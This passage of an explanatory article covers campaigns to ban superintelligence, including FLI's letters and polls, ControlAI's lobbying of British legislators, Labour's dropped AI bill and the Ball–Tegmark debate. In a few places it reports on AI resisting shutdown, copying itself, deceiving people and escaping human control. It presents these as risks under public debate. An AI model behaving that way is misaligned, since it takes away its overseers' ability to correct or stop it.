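# Campaigns to prohibit superintelligence among legislators and public figures

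## What the campaigns ask for and how they came about

Campaigns to prohibit superintelligence try to persuade governments to outlaw building AI far more capable than people before anyone does so. Two non-profit groups lead the best-known efforts: the Future of Life Institute, a think tank with staff in the United States and Europe, and ControlAI, which has briefed British lawmakers since November 2024. Since 2025, both have collected signatures from public figures and legislators on short statements. The statements make different demands, so the significance of a signature depends first on the wording of the statement signed.

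Artificial superintelligence (ASI), or simply superintelligence, means AI that would significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks. This definition comes from the preamble to the Future of Life Institute's October 2025 statement, which *New statement calls for not building superintelligence* reproduces. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a lower bar and usually refers to systems that could compete with the best humans at almost any task.

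The fear of losing control arises because developers train these systems on data instead of writing their behaviour line by line, and cannot fully predict what the next one will do. According to a guest commentary for RUSI, a defence think tank in London, a superintelligent system could improve itself, copy itself and resist being shut down, none of which an atomic bomb can do. If its aims conflicted with human survival, people might be unable to stop it. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate, and Yoshua Bengio, the most-cited computer scientist, warn of extinction on such grounds. Britain's AI Security Institute, the government body that tests advanced models, sees no reliable proof that present safety methods will work on more powerful systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026).

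Sceptics can dispute several steps in this argument. Superintelligence may be impossible or very distant, a highly capable system might not have aims of its own, and people may still be able to switch it off. In its *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), the Future of Life Institute acknowledged that scientists who work on AI every day disagree about AGI, and that its own assumptions might be wrong. Politicians most readily question the timing. Lord Ranger of Northwood, a Conservative peer, told the House of Lords in February 2026 that most experts expect AGI between 2040 and 2045, "if at all" (Parallel Parliament, 2026). By contrast, a forecast published in autumn 2025 in the newsletter of the Center for AI Safety, an American research non-profit, gave a 50% chance of AGI by the end of 2028 and 80% by the end of 2030. When the newsletter appeared, the best AI agent could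 complete 2.5% of the freelance projects in a test called the Remote Labor Index. In November 2026, Anthropic reported 41.3% for its model Claude Fable 5.2. These figures do not show that superintelligence is near, but together they make a confident date in the 2040s difficult to defend.

Another objection is that the campaigns draw attention away from harm that AI already does. Breese (2026), in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*, describes British legislators as torn between preventing a future catastrophe and dealing with present harm, for instance to mental health. The Future of Life Institute replies that doing one does not rule out the other.

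### Four requests that look alike

People who sign a statement acknowledging the risk agree that AI might cause human extinction and that the danger deserves priority, but this does not commit them to supporting any law. Several people have signed such statements while running AI companies.

Binding regulation imposes legal duties on developers, such as handing over test results. A company that meets these duties may continue its work, including work towards superintelligence unless the rules forbid it.

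A pause is a halt for a fixed time, while a prohibition is a legal ban on developing superintelligence, either permanent or lasting until stated conditions are met. The pause and the prohibition that campaigners proposed also differ in scope. The pause they wanted in 2023 would have stopped the training of any model more capable than the best one then on sale. The prohibition they wanted in 2025 would cover only superintelligence, and would last until scientists broadly agree that it can be built safely and the public strongly supports building it.

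Press coverage often conflates the campaigns' demands. Semafor's *New petition calls for ban on AI “superintelligence”* (2025) described the October 2025 text as a call to ban research that could lead to superintelligence, though the signers had asked for a ban on developing it. Even the Center for AI Safety called the proposal a "moratorium", the word the Future of Life Institute had used two years earlier for a government-imposed pause.

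ControlAI wants superintelligence prohibited, and its founder, Andrea Miotti, campaigns for this, but the British version of its *Campaign Statement* is milder. It repeats the warnings of extinction, adds that superintelligent systems "would compromise national and global security", and urges the government to deliver "on its promise to introduce binding regulation on the most powerful AI systems". The version for German lawmakers, also titled *Campaign Statement*, does call for an international regime to prohibit superintelligence. Signers of the British version have therefore endorsed a warning and a request for regulation, but not a ban. Some of them do want a ban. In LabourList's *AI superintelligence regulation is what we owe voters of this generation* (2025), one signer argued for an AI bill that would make the pursuit of superintelligence illegal. But the article quotes the sentence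 about binding regulation as the common ground among more than 100 parliamentarians.

### The letter and the statement of 2023

The public argument began in March 2023 with the Future of Life Institute's open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023). It called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. The pause was to be public and verifiable and include every key developer, and the letter asked governments to impose it if the companies did not agree quickly. Laboratories and outside experts would use the time to write shared safety rules, which independent auditors would check. Systems that followed the rules were meant to be safe "beyond a reasonable doubt". The letter also listed longer tasks for policymakers, including creating new regulators, tracking large stocks of computing power, and establishing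 liability for harm.

The letter has 31,810 signatures. Early signers included Elon Musk, Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, Stability AI co-founder Emad Mostaque, Bengio and the Berkeley professor Stuart Russell, according to The Decoder's *Musk, Wozniak, Bengio*. Institute staff wrote the text after consulting Bengio, Russell and others; the remaining signers saw it only when the institute invited them to sign. Some signers later hedged their support. After a draft leaked, people added false names, and the institute had to tighten its checks.

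Fortune (2023) pointed out that the letter did not explain how anyone would verify a pause. The institute said that the computing power used in a training run is a fair proxy for a model's strength, so a pause could apply above some threshold. It also said that six months was too short for rivals abroad to catch up. But six months was also too short for most of the institutional work the letter listed, and the institute admitted that this work would take longer.

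In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety took a different approach with its one-sentence *Statement on AI Risk*. It reads in part, "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", and ranks this task alongside work against pandemics and nuclear war. The organisers wanted to make it easier for experts to voice this concern and to see how many others shared it. Hinton and Bengio signed, as did the heads of the three leading AI companies, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. Other signatories included Bill Gates, the US congressman Ted Lieu and several professors at Chinese institutions.

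That list was broad largely because the sentence required so little. Altman, Hassabis and Amodei could sign it without changing anything their companies did, whereas following the March letter would have stopped their next training runs. Bengio, Russell and Mostaque signed both. Still, the one-sentence statement has remained politically useful for longer. ControlAI opens its British text by citing AI scientists and company chiefs on the risk of extinction from AI.

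No pause followed. Six months later, Max Tegmark, the institute's co-founder, told The Guardian (2023) that competition had kept executives from stopping by holding them in a "race to the bottom", and that he had never expected the letter to halt work on stronger models. The institute had suggested in its FAQ that the companies would privately welcome a pause and feared only being the one to stop alone. If that is right, appeals to individual companies were bound to fail, and someone with power over all of them would have to act. The Future of Life Institute publicly drew that conclusion in *As Six-Month Pause Letter Expires, Experts Call for Regulation* (2023), which called for laws instead of a pause.

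### Labour's promise and its delay

For a while governments seemed willing to regulate AI. In *The Pause Letter*, written for the institute, Aguirre (2024) looked back on a year in which President Biden had ordered developers to share safety test results, 28 countries had signed the Bletchley Declaration on AI safety at a summit in Britain, and the European Parliament had passed the EU AI Act. Britain's Labour Party, then in opposition, went further than the Conservative government. According to Bird & Bird's *Labour’s plans for AI regulation in the King’s speech*, Labour's technology spokesman, Peter Kyle, said in February 2024 that a Labour government would require AI companies by law to share test data.

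Labour's manifesto for the July 2024 election promised to ensure the safe development of AI by "introducing binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models". ControlAI later built on this promise. It appears in the chapter *Kickstart economic growth*, which also offers support for the AI sector and fewer planning barriers for datacentres. Labour's later policy included both regulation and support for the industry, but the chapter did not say which would take priority if they conflicted.

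The promise softened within weeks of the election. In the King's Speech, in which the monarch reads out the government's plans for legislation, ministers promised only to "seek to establish the appropriate legislation" for developers of the most powerful models (UK government, *The King's Speech 2024*, 2024). The programme included more than 35 bills, but Coulter reported for Reuters, in *Britain's new government aims to regulate most powerful AI models*, that the government had not proposed any specific AI law. Lawyers at Bird & Bird could not tell from the speech or its briefing notes what developers would be required to do.

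US policy then changed when Donald Trump returned to office in January 2025 and revoked Biden's AI order. In February, Vice President JD Vance told a summit in Paris that excessive regulation could hold back innovation, and Britain declined to sign the summit's declaration. By March, Lewis Silkin's *UK government expected to delay AI bill to align with the US* (2025) was describing the bill as postponed and British policy as moving closer to American policy.

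The UK government had meanwhile put AI at the centre of its plans for growth. In its AI Opportunities Action Plan, it promised to increase the country's computing capacity twentyfold and create special zones for datacentres. Critch and Luke, in *What do we Know About Labour’s AI Policy, and will it Work?*, accept that Labour has staked a lot on this but doubt that Britain has the energy and hardware for it. In *New blueprint for AI regulation could speed up planning approvals*, the government calls AI adoption "the defining economic opportunity of the coming decade" and regrets that only 21% of British firms use the technology.

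The government did not bring the bill back. Asked for a timetable in January 2026, the AI minister Kanishka Narayan said that the government does not speculate about future legislation (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). The King's Speech of May 2026 contained no AI bill (Jones, *King's Speech signals diffuse UK digital policy agenda, but no AI bill*, 2026). In June Lord Harper, a Conservative peer, asked in the Lords why the government had dropped its commitment. Baroness Lloyd of Effra replied for the government that AI is a general-purpose technology, that existing regulators know the risks in their own sectors, and that most AI should therefore be regulated "at the point of use" (Parallel Parliament, 2026).

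Rules at the point of use are reasonable for a hospital's diagnostic tool or a bank's credit model, but they are a weak answer to Lord Harper's question and a weaker one to the manifesto, which had singled out a handful of developers. Such rules apply once a system is in use, and the campaigners fear what might happen while a company is still building it. By the end of 2026 a new prime minister, Andy Burnham, was speaking of the danger in much stronger terms, though his government still put an international agreement ahead of any dedicated British law, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026).

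Advocates had few options left after companies ignored a letter and ministers shelved a promise. Aguirre wrote as early as March 2024 that safety would "have to be imposed from the outside" and that lawmakers must now find the courage to impose it. ControlAI began its briefings in Westminster that November, and in its British text it calls on ministers to keep their manifesto commitment. The Future of Life Institute addressed its October 2025 statement to the general public. Both groups appear to reason that a government may revive a neglected commitment if enough legislators and voters ask about it.

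### What a backbencher or a peer can do

A backbencher is a member of the House of Commons who is neither a minister nor an opposition spokesperson. Peers sit in the unelected House of Lords. The easiest way for either to support a campaign is to sign its statement. A signature has no standing in Parliament, and no minister has to reply to it. ControlAI's list also includes members of the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures, who cannot vote on bills at Westminster.

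Speaking in a debate puts an argument on the official record and obliges a minister to respond. Campaigners often help speakers prepare. In December 2025, an MP who spoke on AI safety thanked two members of the group PauseAI and urged colleagues to read its briefing (Parallel Parliament, 2025). Ministers can respond without changing policy, as when Lord Harper asked his question and received only an explanation.

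An amendment is a proposed change to a bill already before Parliament. If both Houses accept it and the bill becomes an Act, the amendment becomes law and binds ministers. A government with a Commons majority can normally vote down amendments it dislikes, and can reverse a defeat in the Lords when the bill returns to the Commons. Ministers can also propose amendments, and theirs are far more likely to pass. Smith (2026) reported in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* that in October 2026 the government tabled its own clause for a cyber security bill, with broad powers to inspect AI companies and test their systems.

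Backbenchers and peers can also introduce a whole bill, known as a private member's bill. One way to do so in the Commons is the Ten Minute Rule, which lets an MP make a short speech arguing for permission to introduce the bill. Once introduced, the bill must still pass every stage in both Houses and receive royal assent before it becomes law. Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI* notes that private members' bills very rarely become law, because parliamentary time is short. An earlier bill on AI regulation from the Conservative peer Lord Holmes fell when Parliament dissolved for the 2024 election, according to Kennedys' *The future of UK AI regulation*.

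Of these four steps, only an amendment or a bill can bind a government, and only after Parliament enacts it. Ministers control most of the Commons timetable, so a backbencher's bill that they oppose usually fails without a vote on its merits.

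## The October 2025 Statement on Superintelligence

On 22 October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published the 30-word *Statement on Superintelligence*, the best-known call for a ban. Its several hundred signers included scientists, retired officials, evangelical leaders and actors, and most were not serving legislators. The statement calls for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" and adds that it should be "not lifted before" two conditions hold. Scientists must broadly agree that developers will build superintelligence safely and keep it under control, and the project must have "strong public buy-in".

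### The prohibition and its two conditions

The ban would cover development, so a company could not build superintelligence even if it kept the system in a laboratory and never sold it. It could still train and sell less capable AI. The statement does not specify who should impose the ban, how to tell whether a project had violated it, or what would happen to a company that did. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, has said that he deliberately left such details for later because experts and legislators can settle them once the political will exists. The Center for AI Safety reported that critics, including former White House AI adviser Dean Ball, objected to the missing details.

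The words "not lifted before" mean that the ban should not end until both conditions hold, but they do not commit signers to ending it then. People who want a permanent ban can therefore sign in good faith, as can people who hope to see superintelligence built within ten years. The institute's launch release, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), includes comments reflecting both outlooks. Yoshua Bengio described what researchers must do "to safely advance toward superintelligence", while the actor Stephen Fry thought there was "simply no need" to reach for it.

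The first condition requires broad scientific agreement that superintelligence *will* be built safely and controllably, which is a judgement about real developers and their precautions. Agreement that it could be built safely in principle would not be enough. Safety and control are separate tests, since a system might do no harm and still be impossible to switch off. The signers do not say how to measure a broad consensus, and the result could depend on whether the AI companies' own researchers are counted.

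Public buy-in is a separate condition from safety, so the ban would stay if every expert judged a design safe but most people still objected. The statement does not specify whether "public" means Americans or everyone whom the system might affect, or whether an opinion poll would be enough to show support. At least one prominent signer, Nate Soares, disliked this condition. Soares, who heads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that has long warned of extinction, wrote in his comment that the public should have no veto over progress, although he thought people were right to object to the race.

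Stuart Russell gave the mildest reading of the statement, calling it "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", but simply a proposal to require adequate safety measures. The sentence he and others signed is stricter than ordinary safety rules, and it contains the word "prohibition". Regulators keep a new drug off the market until its maker has shown that it is safe, but the maker does not also need the public's consent, as the statement requires for superintelligence.

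### Two definitions and three dates

How much the ban would stop depends on how superintelligence is defined. The preamble defines it as a system that beats all humans by a significant margin on "essentially all" cognitive tasks. Hardin's release uses a broader definition, AI capable of outperforming all humans at "most cognitive tasks". A system that narrowly beat the best person at six out of every ten kinds of mental work, but did worse than ordinary people at the other four, would meet the release's definition and fall far short of the preamble's. A legislator who copied the release into a bill would ban much more than the signers had asked for, and the ban would take effect sooner. The preamble appears on the page people signed, so its definition is the better guide to what they supported.

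The release could also mislead readers about when the campaign began. The copy on the institute's website is dated 27 March 2026 and opens with the word "Today", but Bloomberg Law's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) and AFP's *Celebrities, AI giants urge end to superintelligence quest* (2025) both reported the launch on 22 October 2025. The Future of Life Institute's list of open letters gives a third date, 22 September 2025, which may be when the page went up for invited signers.

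### Private recruitment and common knowledge

The organisers had shown the text privately to possible signers for months before the launch. Reporters probably had it in advance too, since Bloomberg Law published its story at 12:01 a.m. New York time. The website displayed ten names most prominently: the AI scientists Bengio, Russell and Geoffrey Hinton, the businessmen Steve Wozniak and Richard Branson, the conservative broadcasters Steve Bannon and Glenn Beck, the former national security adviser Susan Rice, the retired admiral Mike Mullen, and the former Democratic congressman Joe Crowley. The ten included no entertainers or royals, although many headlines led with Prince Harry and his wife Meghan.

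Recruiting in private suited the campaign's stated purpose. According to the preamble, the institute wanted to "create common knowledge" of how many experts and well-known people opposed a rush to superintelligence. The Center for AI Safety had given almost the same aim for its 2023 one-sentence statement on extinction.

A fact is common knowledge in a group when everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. Two legislators, Ana and Ben, might both want a ban but each be willing to speak up only if the other does. If a campaigner privately tells each of them that the other agrees, both know the other's opinion. But Ana doesn't know that Ben has heard hers, so she may expect him to stay silent and stay silent herself. If they then look together at a published list with both their names on it, she no longer has that doubt.

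Publishing several hundred names at once also meant that nobody had to be the first to sign publicly. Tegmark later tried a similar method with employees of the AI companies. He invited those who feared for their careers to promise him that they would sign if a certain number of their colleagues did, such as five or ten.

A list of signatures can show only what the signers have in common. According to the preamble, the statement is meant to reveal opposition to a "rush", which is a weaker position than support for a prohibition. The organisers let each signer add a comment of up to 600 characters, and the comments show that people signed the same sentence for very different reasons.

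### Who signed

The Center for AI Safety called the signers the broadest group ever to endorse an open letter about AI safety. Hinton, Bengio and Russell gave it scientific credibility, as did Andrew Yao, a Chinese winner of the Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science. Five Nobel laureates signed before the launch, and eight had signed by the end of October, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Over 65,000 Sign to Ban the Development of Superintelligence*. The first five were Hinton, the physicists Frank Wilczek and John C. Mather, the economist Daron Acemoğlu, and Beatrice Fihn, who led the campaign against nuclear weapons that won the Peace Prize in 2017. Only Hinton won for work on AI, so the Nobel count is better evidence of concern among eminent people than of agreement among specialists.

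The military and security officials on the list had all left government. Mullen chaired the US Joint Chiefs of Staff under George W. Bush and Barack Obama, and Rice was Obama's national security adviser. Jon Wolfsthal, a former senior director at the National Security Council, wrote that AI as lethal as humanity "must not be unleashed" until its developers and funders know that it cannot escape human control. Strictly, he was objecting to the release of such a system, although the statement he signed calls for a ban on building it.

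Religious signers differed in a similar way. Johnnie Moore, an evangelical leader and early supporter of Donald Trump, called the creation of superintelligent machines "unacceptably dangerous and immoral". Walter Kim, president of the National Association of Evangelicals, objected to racing ahead "without clear and morally informed parameters", which leaves open the possibility of going ahead with such parameters. Paolo Benanti, who advises the pope on AI, also signed.

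Bannon, formerly Trump's chief strategist, and Beck were the most surprising names to find beside Rice's. The organisers wanted them in order to reach Trump's own supporters, as O'Brien (2025), in *Prince Harry, Meghan Markle join with Steve Bannon and Steve Wozniak*, reported for the Associated Press. The pairing made it harder to dismiss the demand as belonging to one party. It did not bring the demand any closer to the White House, whose staff were trying to reduce limits on AI. Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope’s AI advisor call for superintelligence ban* pointed out that Michael Kratsios, Trump's director of science and technology policy, had recently dismissed talk of existential risk. A week before the launch, Trump's adviser David Sacks had accused the AI company Anthropic of fear-mongering. (Transformer's publisher receives donations from the institute, as the article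 discloses.)

Prince Harry and Meghan brought the campaign attention, along with the musicians will.i.am, Kate Bush and Grimes and the actor Joseph Gordon-Levitt. Gordon-Levitt's comment is mostly about current products. He asked whether AI needs to imitate humans, "groom our kids" and make fortunes from advertising, and said that this is what the big companies mean by superintelligence. A company could do all three without building anything that fits the preamble's definition of superintelligence.

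### Elected politicians and missing executives

The headline of Hardin's release mentions policymakers, but nobody named in the release held elected office at the time. Mary Robinson had been president of Ireland in the 1990s. By the end of October, the institute also counted seven former members of the US Congress, from both parties, among the signatories. O'Brien mentions "several British and European parliamentarians", and some of the British ones may have sat in the House of Lords, whose members are not elected. Don Beyer, a sitting Democratic congressman from Virginia, publicly urged developers and policymakers to consider the danger, but he credited the warning to others and did not say he had signed.

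At least one signer held elected office, but probably few did, and the launch publicity named none of them. This was a weakness for a campaign that needs a law. A former president or a retired admiral can lend authority but cannot introduce a bill, and neither faces voters or a party whip who might punish them for signing.

None of the chief executives of the major US AI developers signed. Tegmark told O'Brien that he had written to all of them without expecting them to agree. Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis and Dario Amodei had all signed the 2023 sentence on extinction, but the new statement called for a ban on a goal that some of them were openly pursuing. A month before the launch, Altman had said that superintelligence might arrive within five years, according to AFP. Elon Musk had been the most prominent signer of the 2023 pause letter, and O'Brien noted that he was quietly founding his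 own AI company at the time. Tegmark has said that the new statement was partly meant to separate people who want to build superintelligence safely from people who do not want a race to it at all.

The institute's list of signatories includes researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, as well as the executives Emad Mostaque and Peng Zhang. Signing is a bigger personal risk for an AI company employee than for an actor. Tegmark said someone at one of the top companies had told him they would have signed if not for the likely effect on their career.

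### Counting the signatures

AFP counted more than 700 signers on launch day, and Fortune (2025) more than 1,000. The early names presumably came from the private recruitment. The number rose fast once anyone could sign online, and by that evening the Future of Life Institute was advertising more than 15,000. The Center for AI Safety soon reported more than 50,000. The institute's October newsletter gave the total as almost 65,000, though its headline said over 65,000. Its November newsletter, *Congress Considers Banning State AI Laws... Again* (2025), put the total above 120,000 just over a month after the launch.

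The highest signature count for the Statement on Superintelligence is 134,015, which appeared in the Future of Life Institute's *FLI Open Letters* in February 2026. The page lists several letters and prints each total above the letter's title, so a reader could easily match a total to the wrong letter. About nine-tenths of the statement's signatures had come in by late November 2025. Its total is more than four times the 31,810 listed for the 2023 pause letter.

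According to the Future of Life Institute, the number of signatures had not changed by June 2026. An open petition is very unlikely to gain no signatures in four months, so the institute had probably stopped updating the list. In July 2026 the statement's own website showed only 71,390 signatures, including 5,000 from a parallel petition by Ekō, an online campaigning group. Neither page explains the difference. The website may have been displaying an old count, since 71,390 falls between the totals in the October and November newsletters, or the two pages may count Ekō's signatures differently.

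The institute checks email addresses, filters out spam and duplicates, and has staff review the names it publishes. It also confirms some signatures by contacting the signer directly or finding a public declaration. In the forum post *Statement on Superintelligence*, plex (2025) suggested that Ekō's version involved lighter checks and gave signers more privacy. The total is therefore a reasonable guide to the scale of support, but the well-known names are much more reliable than the last few thousand anonymous ones.

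### What Americans told the pollsters

The second condition for lifting the ban depends on public opinion, and the institute released a survey of it alongside the statement. The polling firm Bryson Gillette questioned 2,000 American adults online between 29 September and 5 October 2025 for *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025). It weighted the sample to match the national population and reported a margin of error of 2.2 percentage points.

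Before giving their opinions, respondents read a description that defined "superhuman AI", much as the preamble defines superintelligence, as systems that "significantly exceed the best human performance across virtually all cognitive tasks". They also read that companies intend to build such systems, that many researchers think these systems could follow expert-level AI within months or weeks, and that supporters expect "enormous benefits" while critics warn of "extreme risks". The description gives both sides, but respondents who had never thought about the subject were partly reacting to what they had just read.

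Three results became the campaign's headline figures. The first, 64%, combines two answers. Transformer reported that 30% of respondents thought nobody should ever develop superhuman AI, and that another 34% would allow it only after confirmation that people can control it and make it safe. The Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) describes this condition as "scientific agreement" on safety. That wording is closer to the text of the statement than the firm's own summary, which uses the word "confirming".

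The 73% is the share who supported "slow, heavily regulated" development of advanced AI, which 12% opposed. Under this approach, development would continue, subject to binding regulation. In the same survey, 64% supported an "immediate pause" until developers prove the technology safe. Respondents judged each approach separately, so at least 37% must have backed both, even though they are different policies. Many people seem to have wanted more caution without choosing a particular way to get it.

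The 5% chose the answer that companies should develop the technology "as quickly as possible", which the institute calls support for the status quo. In the launch release, Tegmark said that "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence", counting everyone outside the 5%. The survey does not support so strong a claim. Bryson Gillette classed 16% of respondents as "bought in" to superhuman AI. This group included the 5%, and the rest were content to leave development to "normal business processes", a position that does not clearly oppose competition between companies. The firm classed another 16% as ambiguous, and a few respondents gave no clear view.

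Another result in the same report contradicts Tegmark more directly. Among the respondents who scored lowest on knowledge of AI, 39% supported "unrestricted development" when asked about it on its own. That group was 15% of the sample, so its supporters alone make up nearly 6% of all respondents. Tegmark did not need to exaggerate the public's opposition. A fairer summary is that 64% of respondents opposed building superhuman AI under present conditions and 16% supported it.

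The institute also stresses that people who know more about AI want tighter safeguards. Among the high scorers, 72% were against superhuman AI under present conditions, compared with 49% of the low scorers. But the test partly measured whether respondents knew that AI can already deceive people and act to prevent its own shutdown, and people who believe this are likely to be more worried. Other signs of familiarity suggest the opposite relationship. People who were bought in were more likely than average to work in technology and to describe their own knowledge as advanced or expert.

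Two-thirds of respondents expected superhuman AI to arrive regardless of their wishes, and 23% thought that government or the limits of technology would prevent it.

The Future of Life Institute polled again on 19 and 20 February 2026, surveying 1,004 likely voters, and published the results in March. *New Poll* (2026) reports that 69% agreed with prohibiting superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus on safety and control, along with strong public support, and 9% disagreed. This poll is the better measure of support for the statement because its question closely follows the statement's wording. It does not show that opposition grew from 64%, because the two polls asked different questions of different populations, and this one had a margin of error of 4.7 points. People also tend to agree with a proposition when a pollster reads them only one. When respondents chose between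 two visions of AI elsewhere in the survey, 10% preferred fast progress without heavy rules, twice the share on which Tegmark had based his 95% figure.

Polls by other organisations give the campaign indirect support. The institute's summary cites a Quinnipiac University poll of April 2025 in which 69% thought the government was doing too little to regulate AI, and Pew research in which 59% had little or no confidence in American companies to use it responsibly. YouGov found in March 2025 that 37% were concerned about AI ending the human race, while 66% in the institute's survey called potential extinction a good reason not to develop superhuman AI. These results are compatible, because people can consider extinction a good reason to stop without expecting it to happen. University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Public Attitudes on AI* (2026) found that American adults had "mixed views" about the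 technology's implications. None of these findings measures support for a ban on superintelligence. The institute believed its 2025 survey was the first large public one on the subject and invited independent researchers to run more.

### From one sentence to 33 principles

The institute next tried to build a lasting coalition from its list of signatories. After several workshops, conservatives, progressives, trade unionists and church leaders met in New Orleans from 26 to 28 January 2026 to agree on a longer text, which appeared on 4 March. *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (Future of Life Institute, 2026) has 33 principles on subjects such as human control, monopoly, childhood, privacy and corporate liability. One would bar AI from ever having legal personhood, and another would introduce criminal penalties for executives whose systems cause catastrophic harm.

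The October 2025 demand reappears as a principle called "No Superintelligence Race", but with weaker wording in two places. Development "should be prohibited until" the two conditions are met, which suggests that the ban would then end, whereas the earlier "not lifted before" left that open. Scientists would also have to agree only that superintelligence "can" be built safely, not that it "will" be. Read literally, this is easier to satisfy, because proof that a safe method exists would be enough even if no company intended to use it. Signing also commits people to less, since endorsers agree only with "the spirit" of the principles. The Project Liberty Institute, for instance, backed the general vision but said some provisions on liability and competition would need more work.

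In return, the institute gained the support of organisations with their own members. *"This is What it Means to be Pro-Human" Declares Broad Coalition* (Hardin, 2026) lists among the supporters the American Federation of Teachers, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, the technology institute of the AFL-CIO trade union federation and the conservative Institute for Family Studies. ControlAI also endorsed the declaration. Bannon, Beck and Rice signed again, and the consumer advocate Ralph Nader joined them. A teachers' union can write to its members and lobby legislators for years, which few of the celebrities who signed in October were likely to do.

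However, the prohibition was no longer the main demand. Among specific principles, Hardin's release mentions personhood, labels for AI-generated content and criminal liability, but not superintelligence. The institute's poll may help explain why. Support for a prohibition was 69%, tied with support for preventing AI monopolies as the lowest published result. 83% wanted operators to be able to shut powerful systems down promptly, and 77% wanted to stop companies from exploiting children.

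The institute's advertising campaign, Protect What's Human, also called for state and federal AI safety rules. It had a budget of up to $8 million and ran in Iowa, Kentucky, Maine, Michigan and North Carolina. Opponents made little distinction between these rules and a ban. Dawn (2026) reported that leading figures in Silicon Valley and the White House dismissed the institute's efforts as "AI doomerism" that would slow innovation and help China.

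In March 2026 Florida's governor, Ron DeSantis, directed state agencies to work with the Future of Life Institute on training for crisis counsellors and a form for reporting harm from AI. The effort targeted companion chatbots. Later that year the institute held a Pro-Human Assembly in Washington, D.C., and visited Pope Leo XIV.

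## The argument over whether superintelligence can be banned

Dean Ball, who had helped write the Trump administration's AI Action Plan as a White House adviser, soon criticised the October 2025 statement. He told the podcast host Robert Wiblin that some form of superintelligence will very likely arrive within 20 years, but he objects that one sentence in favour of a ban hides the choices a government would face in carrying it out.

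### Ball's objections

Ball called the statement counterproductive and silly. He said it lacked detail and argued that people who happily endorse the aim might balk at the powers needed to achieve it. Any workable version, he wrote, "would not feel nice to sign". The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who signed the statement, covered the exchange in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*.

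Max Tegmark, who had left those details out on purpose, pointed out that people rightly called for a ban on child labour before anyone had settled the legal meaning of "child" or "labour". Ball replied that restrictions on child labour are far easier to enforce. He is right, because an inspector can see a child in a factory, while a forbidden training run may look from outside like any other heavy use of a data centre. Tegmark's comparison therefore supports little more than calling for a ban before its terms are defined.

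Within weeks, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) offered a mechanism, a full draft treaty that would postpone superintelligence until adequate safeguards exist, potentially for decades. The paper acknowledges that no government will adopt the treaty immediately and proposes reaching it in stages.

Ball also argued that a ban would either fail or concentrate power dangerously. Unless countries coordinate, he said, someone will build superintelligence soon after it becomes possible. But coordination would create a global body strong enough to stop every laboratory on earth, which he considers dangerous in itself. He extended the argument in November 2025 in *Max Tegmark vs. Dean Ball*, a debate on Liron Shapira's podcast. He argued that theory alone cannot establish whether superintelligence is safe, so someone has to build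 at least large parts of it under controlled conditions. Under a ban, only a specially authorised group could do so, and that group would hold a monopoly.

Ball said he would have kept quiet if the statement had simply opposed ever building superintelligence. This surprised Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who signed it, because he had imagined that the organisers added the conditions to win over people like Ball. A ban that ends on proof of safety seems to require someone authorised to build superintelligence, while a permanent ban does not, which helps explain Ball's remark. Strictly, though, the statement doesn't require an authorised builder either, because the words "not lifted before" do not oblige any government to seek the proof.

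Mowshowitz complained that Ball offered only two options, building superintelligence at the first opportunity or accepting a world authority with unchecked power. Campaigners for a ban cite the restrictions that governments have placed on ozone-destroying chemicals, human cloning and the spread of nuclear weapons without setting up a world state. These precedents weaken Ball's dilemma but do not remove it, because several countries acquired nuclear weapons despite the restrictions, and a single violation of a superintelligence ban might be enough to cause the disaster it was meant to prevent.

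The usual objection in Washington is that China would continue if America stopped. Tegmark thinks this confuses the race for economic and military advantage, which countries win by building AI tools they can control, with a race to release something uncontrollable, which he considers suicidal. He expects the Chinese Communist Party to forbid the second because it would lose power too. As evidence, he repeated Elon Musk's account of warning senior Chinese officials about this risk in 2023. Tegmark says China's first AI regulations followed within a month, but a second-hand anecdote is weak evidence for so large a claim. Tristan Harris, another signer, gave a somewhat better example, the agreement between China and the United States to keep AI out of nuclear command, which he says Xi Jinping personally requested. But that agreement did not require either government to give up a commercially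 valuable technology.

### Can a law avoid defining superintelligence?

Any law that bans superintelligence by name, including the bill that the British MP Alex Sobel later brought to the Commons, has to define it. Ball expects legislators to define it too broadly. He described a system that solves the outstanding problems in mathematics, speeds up many sciences, and reasons about law and writes code better than any person. He guessed that it would exist by about 2030 and saw no reason to think it dangerous, yet a ban could easily cover it. His example is much less hypothetical now. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), describes AI as surpassing human capabilities "in domain after domain".

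Tegmark answered that the law need not define superintelligence. Before a drug company can sell a medicine, it has to run trials, measure the benefits and side effects, and satisfy independent experts who have no money at stake. He wants AI to be regulated the same way, by an equivalent of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). The government would list the harms that society will not accept, such as teaching terrorists to make biological weapons or escaping human control. The developer would then have to make a convincing argument, which engineers call a safety case, that its system will not cause them.

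His main illustration was thalidomide, a drug for morning sickness that caused severe birth defects. A rule against medicines that cause missing limbs, he said, would have let through one that damaged the kidneys instead. (Tegmark also said that it had harmed more than 100,000 American babies, which is badly wrong. The FDA refused to approve thalidomide at the time, and most of the victims were born elsewhere. The true history suits his argument better.)

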